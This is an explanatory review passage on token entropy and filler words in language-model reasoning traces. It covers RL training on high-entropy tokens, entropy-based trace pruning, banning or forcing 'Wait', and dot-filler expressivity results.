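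Wang, Yu and colleagues also averaged the entropy of each common token across all its occurrences. Words that connect parts of an argument or introduce an assumption, such as "wait", "however", "since", "thus" and "suppose", had the highest averages. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) describes the same division in both wrong and right solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so entropy doesn't indicate whether the reasoning is going well.

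Wang, Yu and colleagues call tokens with entropy above 0.672 forking tokens. Bigelow and colleagues had already used that name for a much stricter category, tokens whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. A word such as "since" can have high entropy simply because the model could equally have written "because", even if swapping the two wouldn't change the answer.

### Changing the temperature at uncertain positions

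Wang, Yu and colleagues tested whether these tokens are forks by changing the sampling temperature. A temperature T turns each probability p into a value proportional to p^(1/T), so temperatures below 1 favour likely tokens and temperatures above 1 make the choice more even. They used one temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 and another everywhere else, varying one while keeping the other at 1.

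Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions reduced AIME scores more than lowering it at other positions. Raising it at the other positions could make the model write nonsense, and gave much lower scores than raising it at high-entropy positions. Wang, Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that high-entropy tokens determine the direction of the reasoning.

Most of this difference would appear in any text, however. Suppose there are two candidates:

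| Probabilities at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 99.99% and 0.01% | 91% and 9% |
| 70% and 30% | 84% and 16% | 60% and 40% |

Where the model is nearly certain, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing, while raising it makes an unlikely token nine times as common. Most of the trace consists of such positions, so errors would accumulate quickly. Moderately raising the temperature at uncertain positions improved the scores. This result is more informative because it suggests that some of the choices there affect the answer, though it doesn't show which ones or how many.

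### Training on the top 20%

The main experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. One version used every token in the update, and the other used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 responses per question.

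| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Six benchmarks, all tokens | Six benchmarks, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Leaving out 80% of the tokens did not hurt the smallest model and helped the two larger ones. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on programming problems, although its training data was mostly mathematics.

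The largest gains are on small tests. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 11 points amount to about three more problems solved. On the MATH500 and Minerva benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model gained only 0.5 and 0.1 points. Models trained on the top 20% also wrote longer responses, and some of the gain may come from the extra length. The 14-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 7,628 tokens instead of 4,752.

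The 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well when trained on the 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens with the highest entropy. The larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with every token. Training only on the bottom 80% made the 8-billion-parameter model much less accurate than ordinary training did. Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude from these results that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all of the improvement in reasoning.

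There is a simpler reason why the bottom 80% teaches a model so little. Training changes the score z that the model gives each token before it converts scores into probabilities. When the model writes token a, the update pushes up a's score in proportion to

∂ log p(a) / ∂zₐ = 1 − p(a)

At a probability of 99% the push is 0.01, and at 50% it is 0.5. Tokens the model was almost sure to write therefore produce almost no update, however much they contribute to the answer. So the failure of the bottom 80% shows that reinforcement learning needs positions where the model has real alternatives, but it is weak evidence about whether the answer depends on the other tokens.

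### Would a random fifth do as well?

The table compares the top 20% of tokens with all tokens, but it doesn't show how well a random 20% would have done. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B-Base in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. In a first set of runs, training on a random 20% reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for all tokens.

In a second set, with more data, the average score over four benchmarks was 34.4 for all tokens, 33.7 for a random 20% and 34.4 for high-entropy tokens only. The 0.7-point difference between high-entropy and random tokens is within the variation between runs. On AIME, high-entropy tokens had the lowest score, 1.8%, against 5.8% for all tokens and 8.1% for random ones. The 80/20 experiments would suggest the opposite, but with scores this low the result depends on very few problems.

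Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, found a much bigger difference. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B three times per method on mathematics problems in text form and tested it on AIME 2024. Training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave an average score of 21.4%, compared with 16.4% for a random 20% and 20.0% for all tokens. The lead over random selection is well outside the variation between runs. The lead over all tokens is less certain, because one of the three high-entropy runs scored 20.0%, below the best run with all tokens.

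The two groups used different models and data, which may explain why random selection did almost no harm in one case and cost 3.6 points in the other. Neither comparison covers a 32-billion-parameter model, the size at which entropy selection had gained most. Entropy may well be a good way to choose positions for training, but how much it adds over choosing them at random is still uncertain. (The section on training covers other ways of selecting tokens.)

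### Few uncertain tokens belong to a plan

If high-entropy tokens set the direction of the reasoning, many of them should belong to phrases that plan it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, checked this. They built a list of planning phrases in three steps:

1. They collected all sequences of three to five words or tokens from a large set of successful solutions.
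2. They grouped the sequences by meaning, using an embedding model.
3. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

The idea is that a phrase such as "let's try a different approach" can appear in solutions to many problems, whereas a particular calculation fits only one. Any token inside a listed phrase counts as a planning token.

More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. In the example trace that Wang, Xu and colleagues highlight, most of the other high-entropy tokens reflect variation in phrasing, in both plans and calculations.

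The second figure partly reflects how rare planning tokens are. If over half of them fall in the top 30%, then by Bayes' rule

P(planning | high entropy) / P(planning) = P(high entropy | planning) / P(high entropy) > 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.7

A high-entropy token is therefore at least 1.7 times as likely as an average token to belong to a planning phrase. But more than nine in ten high-entropy tokens are not planning tokens, so high entropy alone is not enough to identify one.

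Wang, Xu and colleagues describe the list of phrases as precise but not exhaustive, so it misses unusual plans. It also counts every word in a phrase, even those that are hardly decisions, such as "approach" after "let's try a different". A token can also change the answer without expressing a plan. In the problem about the spectators at a match, the decisive word was a noun in an ordinary statement of what to calculate.

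Some researchers add a filter to deal with this mixture. *ARES* (2025), a training method for models that reason about images and text, counts a token as high-entropy only if it is in the top 5% and also on a list of words that a GPT model judged relevant to reasoning. The list leaves out digits, single letters and placeholders. The need for it suggests that entropy alone selected many tokens that the designers didn't consider reasoning. Leaving out digits is questionable for mathematics, though, since a calculation can go wrong at a digit.

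### Tokens that depend on an image

Jin and colleagues also trained the vision-language model on mathematics problems with images. Averaged over five visual benchmarks and three runs, it scored 56.5 when trained with all tokens, 56.2 with the top 20% by entropy and 56.0 with a random 20%. The advantage of selecting by entropy over selecting at random had nearly disappeared.

Jin and colleagues say that the mechanism "collapses" here, but all the methods score nearly the same on these benchmarks. The same model averages about 52.2 on them before training, so using only a random fifth of the tokens still produced nearly nine tenths of the improvement. With a larger training set and seven benchmarks, training on the top 20% of tokens again did worse than training on all of them, by 0.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.8 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The evidence against entropy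 selection is consistent, but the losses are small.

To find out what entropy was missing, Jin and colleagues added noise to the image and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at each position. They treated the 20% of tokens with the largest changes as image-dependent and compared them with the 20% that had the highest entropy. The high-entropy set missed 41% of the image-dependent tokens. A random 20% of tokens would miss 80% of them on average, so entropy picks out image-dependent tokens far better than chance.

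The tokens that entropy selection misses tend to be ones that the image makes certain. When a model reads a length off a diagram, the picture rules out every other number, so the entropy is low even though the solution may depend on that number. In one flowchart problem, entropy selection missed words such as "greater", which referred to a condition in the chart, but selected the typesetting commands for fractions and the answer box, along with words such as "follows" and "we". Formatting tokens can have high entropy because there is often more than one acceptable way to lay out a formula.

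A score that multiplies entropy by dependence on the image worked better than either alone. Training on the 20% of tokens with the highest scores raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 58.8, compared with 57.1 for all tokens and 57.9 for a version without entropy.

### Pruning by entropy and pruning at random

The studies described so far used entropy to choose tokens for training, but it can also help decide which parts of a finished trace to keep. Some researchers recommended cutting low-entropy text because it is predictable, while others recommended cutting high-entropy text because it is noise. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio, Scalena and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of this work tested only mathematics and had no random baseline.

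They used six models from three families on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Each model wrote eight traces per problem. The test then went like this:

1. Rank the sentences of a trace by their average token entropy.
2. Keep the lowest-ranked or highest-ranked sentences until they fill a set share of the trace. The shares ran from 1% to 90%.
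3. Put the kept sentences back in their original order, close the trace and make the model answer at once.
4. Compare the accuracy with that of the full trace, and with the accuracy after keeping random sentences.

The table averages the results over all the shares. A score of 1 would mean the shortened traces were as good as the full ones. The columns for low and high entropy give the difference from random selection.

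| Model | AIME 2025, random | Low entropy | High entropy | ZebraLogic, random | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.93 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.93 | +0.01 | −0.06 | 0.95 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.91 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.97 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.87 | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.88 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
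| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.89 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

Neither kind of entropy selection reliably beat random selection on any task. Low-entropy selection was ahead by 0.01 or 0.02 in a few cases, mostly with the Qwen models, and well behind in others. The largest gain over random selection came when Candussio and colleagues kept the sentences with the highest share of digits. This improved Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy by 0.10 on AIME 2025 and 0.16 on AIME 2026, but most other models gained little or lost accuracy.

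Random selection does surprisingly well here. Qwen3-4B kept on average 77% of its full accuracy on AIME 2025 when between 1% and 30% of its sentences were retained at random. This is probably largely because long traces often state the answer more than once, and the procedure doesn't remove it. If five sentences contain the answer, a random 30% of the sentences has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including at least one of them, and the model can then copy the answer without using any of the reasoning.

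The experiment therefore tests whether the kept text is sufficient for an answer, and it can be sufficient because the model copies the answer from it. This applies to every selection method, so the comparison with the random baseline is still fair, but the scores don't measure how much of the reasoning the kept sentences preserve.

### Low-entropy tokens and digits

Candussio and colleagues then repeated the test with single tokens. This time low entropy seemed to be a good guide in mathematics. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.49 of its full accuracy with random tokens, 0.82 with low-entropy tokens and 0.13 with high-entropy ones. Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-E4B also did better with low-entropy tokens, but the two gpt-oss models did not. The advantage disappeared for the Qwen models on the logic puzzles.

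Their explanation is that many low-entropy tokens in mathematics are digits. When a number comes next, a model that writes one digit at a time has only ten likely choices, and the preceding calculation usually determines the right one. Keeping low-entropy tokens therefore keeps most of the numbers.

If that explanation is right, removing the digits from the low-entropy tokens should lower the score, and Qwen3-4B's did fall from 0.82 to zero. But digits alone were not enough either, scoring only 0.05. One example asks for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27. When a trace was cut to the 10% of its tokens with the lowest entropy, leaving a string of digits, plus signs and powers, gpt-oss-20b still answered 27. Given only the numbers, it answered 729, although "27" appeared in the string several times.

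The test without digits removes every statement of the answer as well as the intermediate results, because AIME answers are whole numbers. A version that removed only the answer would show how much the other numbers contribute.

Digits can't explain every case. On ZebraLogic, keeping low-entropy tokens gave gpt-oss-20b a score 0.09 higher than keeping random tokens, and excluding digits didn't change that lead. Candussio and colleagues also tested the claim that deleting high-entropy tokens makes answers more accurate. Keeping only low-entropy tokens scored higher than the full trace in 2.5% of the settings they tested, and never by more than chance could explain.

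### Restoring the original internal states

The model doesn't normally read strings of bare digits, so a low score could result from the unfamiliar format rather than a lack of information in the digits. To separate the two, Candussio and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on the full trace and saved its internal state at every token and layer. Then they ran it on the same shortened trace, replacing the state at each kept token with the one saved from the full trace.

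The table shows how much of the trace the six models needed, on average, to keep 90% of their full accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Tokens kept | Text only | With original states |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Never reached | 9% |
| Low entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Low entropy, no numbers | Never reached | 70% |
| High entropy | 93% | 78% |

Patching helped every method, as one would expect if each state already contains information from earlier text. It helped most with numbers. A tenth of the trace was enough if it consisted of numbers with their original states, but it still took more than three quarters with high-entropy tokens.

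The model had to read the whole trace to produce those states, so this result doesn't show that it could have done without the other 91%. The state patched in for a "42" can contain information from much of the sentence around it. Some of the patched numbers are probably the final answer, with a state that marks it as such. Candussio and colleagues treat patching as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to shorten traces. They conclude that the information is spread over the whole trace, which fits the finding that patching a random third of the tokens was enough.

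Newline tokens with their original states, however, left accuracy on AIME 2025 at or close to zero in all six models, and tokens that end sentences did little better. The newlines in these traces didn't hold enough for the model to answer from them alone, even though Ma and Rui had found that the newline in a couplet can hold the coming rhyme. That finding had suggested that line breaks might summarise the step before them.

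However, a mathematical trace has far fewer newlines than numbers, which puts newlines at a disadvantage when the score averages over all the shares. Comparing them with an equal number of random tokens would show whether newlines are unusually poor or just too few. Even if newlines did worse than the random tokens, the model might still use its newline states when the rest of the trace is present.

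With patching, compared with random tokens, numbers did about as well or somewhat worse on the science questions and scored 0.12 to 0.43 lower on the logic puzzles. So which tokens suffice depends on the task, and in mathematics they happen to be ones the model predicts easily.

### Choosing what to train and choosing what to keep

High-entropy tokens can be useful for training and nearly useless as a summary of the trace. Training changes the model's choices, so it requires positions where the model could have written something else. A shortened trace has to supply information, and the tokens that carry it may have had low entropy.

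The pens problem from the first section shows the difference. The model is almost sure to write "42", so training changes little at that token, but keeping "42" in a shortened trace gives the model a useful number. The opening "Okay" would probably be in the top 20% of tokens by entropy, but it can be cut from the trace without losing anything.

Training can also tolerate such filler better than pruning can. Entropy selects both decisive and harmless tokens, but the updates to a harmless token roughly cancel over many responses, so the reward separates the two kinds. Pruning has no later step to separate them, so every stock phrase selected takes the place of something that might have helped.

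For the same reason, success in training doesn't show that most high-entropy tokens are decisive, since a minority would be enough. Yang and colleagues' rollouts at high-entropy positions are consistent with only a minority being decisive, because much of the average gap they measured between candidate tokens could be noise. But nearly all of their positions were in the top 5% by entropy, so a comparison with ordinary tokens would need rollouts at randomly chosen positions in the same traces. Those would show how much more often a high-entropy token changes the answer than an ordinary one does.

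## Banning or forcing words such as "Wait" and "Hmm"

Discourse markers such as "Wait" and "Hmm" are hard to classify as filler or not, because they contain nothing about the problem but often begin a correction. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, counted an average of 106 such markers per response in 6,023 responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model.

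Researchers test these words by banning or forcing them. To ban them, the software sets their scores to a large negative number before the model samples each token. Their probabilities become practically zero, and those of the other tokens grow in proportion. If "Wait" had a probability of 60%, "So" 30% and "The" 10%, banning "Wait" would leave "So" with 75% and "The" with 25%. To force a word when the model is about to end its trace, the software replaces the end marker with "Wait" and lets the model continue.

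### Peaks of information about the answer

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, argue that these words are essential. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

This is hard to compute for internal states with thousands of dimensions, so Qian and colleagues used a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

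HSIC = tr(K C L C) / (n − 1)²

Here n is the number of pairs, each with one state from the trace and one for the correct answer. K contains the similarity between every two trace states, L does the same for the answer states, C subtracts the averages, and tr sums the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The similarity of two states a distance d apart is exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ sets the scale. HSIC is high when pairs with similar trace states also have similar answer states. It measures statistical dependence, not an amount of information in bits.

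Qian and colleagues computed this for the last layer of six reasoning models on 100 MATH problems. They counted a position as a peak if its value exceeded the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, the usual rule for outliers in a box plot. Between 0.5% and 4.8% of positions were peaks, depending on the model. They then applied the model's output layer to the state at each peak and took the most probable token. In most of the models, "So", "Let", "Hmm", "Okay" and "The" were among the most common tokens.

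These peaks are weak evidence that the words themselves matter. Qian and colleagues define the state at each step as the one from which the model predicts the next token, so the peak occurs before "Hmm" is in the text. The traces averaged only 490 to 512 tokens, which suggests a cap at 512. The sample may consist largely of openings, where "Okay", "So" and "Let" are common anyway. HSIC also needs many pairs, but Qian and colleagues plot a separate curve for each problem without explaining which pairs they used.

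They also prove that a model's chance of error is limited when its states together hold a lot of information about the answer. But the proof counts only the information each state adds to the earlier ones, and a peak may repeat what those states already held.

Banning the words is a more direct test. When Qian and colleagues banned more and more of the peak words, accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell substantially, though not at every step. Banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. This control is weak if the model rarely writes the random tokens, because banning a word that would not have appeared changes nothing. Banning equally common words, such as "the" and "is", would be a fairer comparison.

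### A ban that costs little

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*. They took frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 and banned 17 of them, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "check". They banned every token that contained a listed word, except accidental matches such as "Ohio" for "oh", which they excluded by hand.

The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the ban. The first three models were trained with reinforcement learning. Wang, Feng and colleagues class the other five as distilled, meaning they learned by imitating a stronger model's traces.

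| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in length, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | −14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 | −18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 | −15% |
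| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 | −32% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 | −38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 | −40% |

Each AIME figure comes from five runs on 30 problems, so the difference between two figures has a standard error of up to about 5 points from sampling noise. The changes for the first three models on AIME are well within that, so these models apparently did about as well with the ban, and their traces were shorter. Skipping the trace altogether lowered accuracy far more. QwQ-32B scored only 40.0% on AIME 2025 when it was told in the prompt that its thinking was finished.

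The distilled models lost 9 to 17 points on AIME 2025. Even Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 63.1% on GPQA's science questions. So the claim that the ban barely lowers accuracy holds for the models trained with reinforcement learning when they are tested on competition mathematics, but much less well for distilled models or on science questions.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies partly agree. Qian and colleagues analysed R1-Distill-Qwen-7B among other models, and the table shows that the ban lowered that model's scores on both AIME tests. The remaining disagreement has several possible causes.

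**The word lists** are quite different. Qian and colleagues published 15 peak words, which they used in a forcing experiment after removing punctuation and other tokens with little meaning.

| List | Words |
|---|---|
| On both | wait, hmm, but, maybe, now |
| Qian and colleagues only | so, let, I, okay, first, then, since, therefore, if, to |
| Wang, Feng and colleagues only | again, ah, alternative, alternatively, another, any, check, double-check, however, oh, other, verify |

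If they banned similar words, their test removed much of the ordinary vocabulary of a derivation. A model that can't write "let", "if", "since" or "therefore" has trouble defining a variable or drawing a conclusion, whether or not it needs to express doubt. The other list mostly contains words for doubt and checking.

Models also replace banned words with equivalents. When Qian and colleagues banned "Wait", a model wrote "But wait" instead, and they suggest that such substitutions may explain why accuracy sometimes recovered as the ban grew. The longer list of Wang, Feng and colleagues blocks this substitution but not others. In one of their examples, the vision model QvQ-72B-Preview was describing a video in English and wrote the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word for "other". The list included all three English words.

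A model can also check its work without any of the banned words. Qwen3-32B had to find x + y for positive numbers satisfying y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y². Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times. With the ban, it still rejected the invalid root and substituted its solution into both equations. So Wang, Feng and colleagues show that these models can do without certain words, but not that they can do without self-checking.

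The distilled models lost more on harder tests. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 1 point on AMC 2023, the easiest of the three tests, and 8 to 9 on the AIME tests. Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to how the models learned to reason. Size alone doesn't explain it, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus builds on phi-4, which is no larger than Qwen3-14B. But on AIME 2025, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B scored well above Qwen3-32B without the ban, so unusually high starting scores may have exaggerated the two smaller models' losses.

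The last possible cause is that a ban changes the trace's length as well as its wording. Wang, Feng and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the trace hadn't ended after 32,768 tokens. Stopping a model from repeating itself therefore raises accuracy, which can cancel the loss from any useful corrections the ban also prevents.

Ding and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happens. They penalised eight markers in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which shortened its responses to MATH500 problems by about 1,000 tokens and left accuracy about the same at every level of difficulty. Failures that they attributed to excessive reflection and running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%. If these are shares of all failures, and the total hardly changed, other kinds of failure became more than four times as common. Many of these may come from problems that the model couldn't solve either way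 but now answers wrongly instead of never finishing.

Repeated markers may also be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* describes a geometry problem where the model found the right answer, made a small slip while verifying it, and then wrote "Wait" repeatedly as it tried to resolve the contradiction. The paper's method ends the trace, rather than banning words, when the average entropy of recent tokens rises far enough above the average for the whole trace. The paper treats this rise as a sign that such words are piling up.

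### Forcing the model to continue

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) popularized forcing "Wait" with their paper *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, then added "Wait" to keep the resulting model, s1-32B, from stopping. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to finish. After the forced "Wait", it rereads the question, recounts and gets three.

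Forcing "Wait" raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems solved to 17. The gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait". Blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

They also tested whether the choice of word matters, by blocking the end marker twice and appending different words or nothing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Ending | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
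|---|---|---|---|
| Not blocked | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Blocked, no word | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Blocked, "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Blocked, "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Blocked, "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

"Wait" beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem, so the table doesn't show that "Wait" is special. All three words did better than no word on MATH500 and GPQA, so adding one seems to help when the model is forced to continue, perhaps because the model's text so far already reads as finished. But compared with letting the model stop, the gain was only four of 198 questions on GPQA and zero on MATH500.

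*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) questions the wider claim that accuracy rises with the length of thinking under this method. It attributes most of the rise to the other half of the method, which caps the trace. A low cap cuts accuracy and raising the cap restores it, so the curve rises even if the model never does better than it would without a cap. Appending "Wait" had inconsistent effects, because the model may switch back and forth between solutions, abandoning right answers as well as wrong ones.

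Qian and colleagues also forced their own peak words at the end of traces. On GSM8K, accuracy with forcing kept rising at budgets above 1,024 tokens, where the ordinary model levelled off. On AIME 2024, forcing lowered accuracy slightly at some intermediate budgets and raised it only above 6,144 tokens. The ordinary model can't use a larger budget once it has stopped, so the forced version had more tokens to work with. Separating the effect of the words from the effect of the extra tokens would require a version that continues without a forced word.

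### Do apparent insights raise accuracy?

A "Wait" followed by a new approach can look like a sudden insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such moments in more than a million traces. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO on mathematics, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also on cryptic crosswords and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. They saved copies of the models during training and had GPT-4o judge whether each trace changed strategy partway through. Traces without cue words such as "wait" counted as having no change.

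About 6.3% of the traces changed strategy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 2.6% with a change and 16.4% without one, but this comparison is misleading because more than four fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without one. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem and adjusted for sampling temperature, this gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. On crosswords, traces with a change were more accurate (20.1% against 9.6%), but the same adjustment reduced the difference to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

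Even the 8 points don't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may change strategy when its attempt is already going badly, and the answer would often have been wrong anyway. The same goes for Ding and colleagues' finding that wrong responses contain twice as many markers as right ones, since hard problems lead to both longer traces and more errors.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also set a stricter test for an "Aha!" moment. All earlier copies of the model must have failed at the problem and rarely changed strategy on it, and the current copy must do better when it changes strategy than it does overall. Fewer than 2% of samples passed. That is partly a matter of definition, because the test excludes every problem that an earlier copy could solve reliably.

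Finally, they ran each prompt a second time with an added instruction that began with "Wait" and told the model to reconsider and think step by step. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Accuracy on crosswords rose by less than half a point. This is better evidence than the comparison of unprompted changes, because the researchers decided when to intervene. But they added two sentences, so we can't attribute the gain to "Wait". A neutral instruction of the same length would have been a useful control.

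### From a kind of word to one occurrence

Banning words such as "Wait" shows whether a model can do as well using other words, which is what someone who wants shorter traces needs to know. But unchanged accuracy doesn't mean that every occurrence was padding. Suppose that on 100 problems "Wait" leads a model to correct five wrong answers and abandon five right ones. Banning it would change ten answers and leave accuracy the same. Comparing the success rate on each problem over many runs, with and without the ban, would reveal these changes.

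A drop in accuracy also doesn't show which occurrences were useful. A ban applies from the first token, so the new trace may diverge from the original long before the "Wait" in question, and the model may never reach the situation in which it wrote that word. Occurrences that read alike can also have different effects. Du and colleagues found two such self-checks in one geometry trace, and only one changed the outcome.

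A researcher can test one occurrence of "Wait" by blocking the word at that position only, as Lin and colleagues did with critical tokens, and comparing the results with rollouts that keep it. The researcher also has to check the blocked rollouts for substitutes such as "But wait". Many single occurrences probably have little advantage. Ding and colleagues found that, in the 100 responses with the most "wait"s, the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. Since the size of a token's advantage can't exceed 1 − p, those occurrences changed the chance of a right answer by at most 12 percentage points on average.

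## Replacing reasoning with dots, numbers or other meaningless tokens

When a model can't write "Wait", it writes something else instead. In another kind of experiment, researchers replace all the meaningful text between the question and the answer with a row of dots, a list of numbers or a repeated word. This keeps the length of the text, so the model has extra positions to compute at but no written reasoning. The same sequence follows every question and contains no information about any particular problem. Any rise in accuracy must therefore come from something other than the tokens' meaning.

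### Extra positions add width but not depth

A hundred dots add a hundred internal states to every layer, and each can collect information from the question and the dots before it. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, point out that the number of attention operations also grows. An attention head can compare each position with itself and all earlier ones, so a text of T tokens has T(T + 1) / 2 pairs. Adding 100 dots to a 50-token question raises the number of pairs from 1,275 to 11,325.

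The model does all this extra work in parallel. A result still has to move up a layer to reach a later position, so the number of layers limits the longest chain of dependent steps. Writing the result out as a token returns it to the bottom layer, where a new chain can start. A dot doesn't return the result, because the next symbol is a dot whatever the model has computed.

Theorists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, where each gate can test whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. A longer input may need more gates but not more layers, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length n.

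Earlier proofs had placed transformers that answer at once in TC⁰. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain why dots don't take them out of it. Suppose that a circuit of fixed depth with at most Nᶜ gates can imitate the transformer on N tokens. With nᵏ dots after an input of length n, the circuit needs at most

(n + nᵏ)ᶜ ≤ (2nᵏ)ᶜ = 2ᶜ nᵏᶜ

gates. That is still a constant times a power of n, and the depth hasn't changed. Theorists generally believe that some step-by-step problems lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether any path connects two points in a network. If they are right, sufficiently long written reasoning can solve such problems at every size and dots can't.

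Dots do add power within TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that slightly idealised transformers can solve every problem in the class given enough blank tokens. With nᵏ blanks, each one can check a different way of choosing k items from the input. They also show that running a block of layers repeatedly supplies the depth that blanks can't. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, assign a token to every gate and wire of a circuit, and use two transformer layers to imitate one circuit layer. They prove that the extra tokens let transformers with fixed precision, meaning a fixed number of digits, solve new problems. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), these results hardly depend on attention type or model width. They do depend on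 precision, because padded transformers with fixed precision reach only AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no counting gates.

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The proofs also concern inputs that grow without limit. A model with 60 layers has enough depth for quite a few dependent steps, so the TC⁰ bound doesn't rule out dots helping with a short chain of reasoning.

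### No gain from dots in 2023

Lanham and colleagues also replaced their chat model's traces with dots, varying the length in steps of five tokens from zero up to the longest of 100 traces for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight tasks, and it fell slightly on some. In a separate test, they reworded the beginnings of traces and let the model continue, and accuracy stayed about the same. So neither the extra token positions nor the exact phrasing seems to explain why reasoning helped this model.

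However, AQuA was the only one of these tasks where even a full written trace had helped much, so the others were unlikely to show a gain from dots. On AQuA, dots reproduced none of the improvement. Pfau and colleagues add that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

### Teaching a small model to use dots

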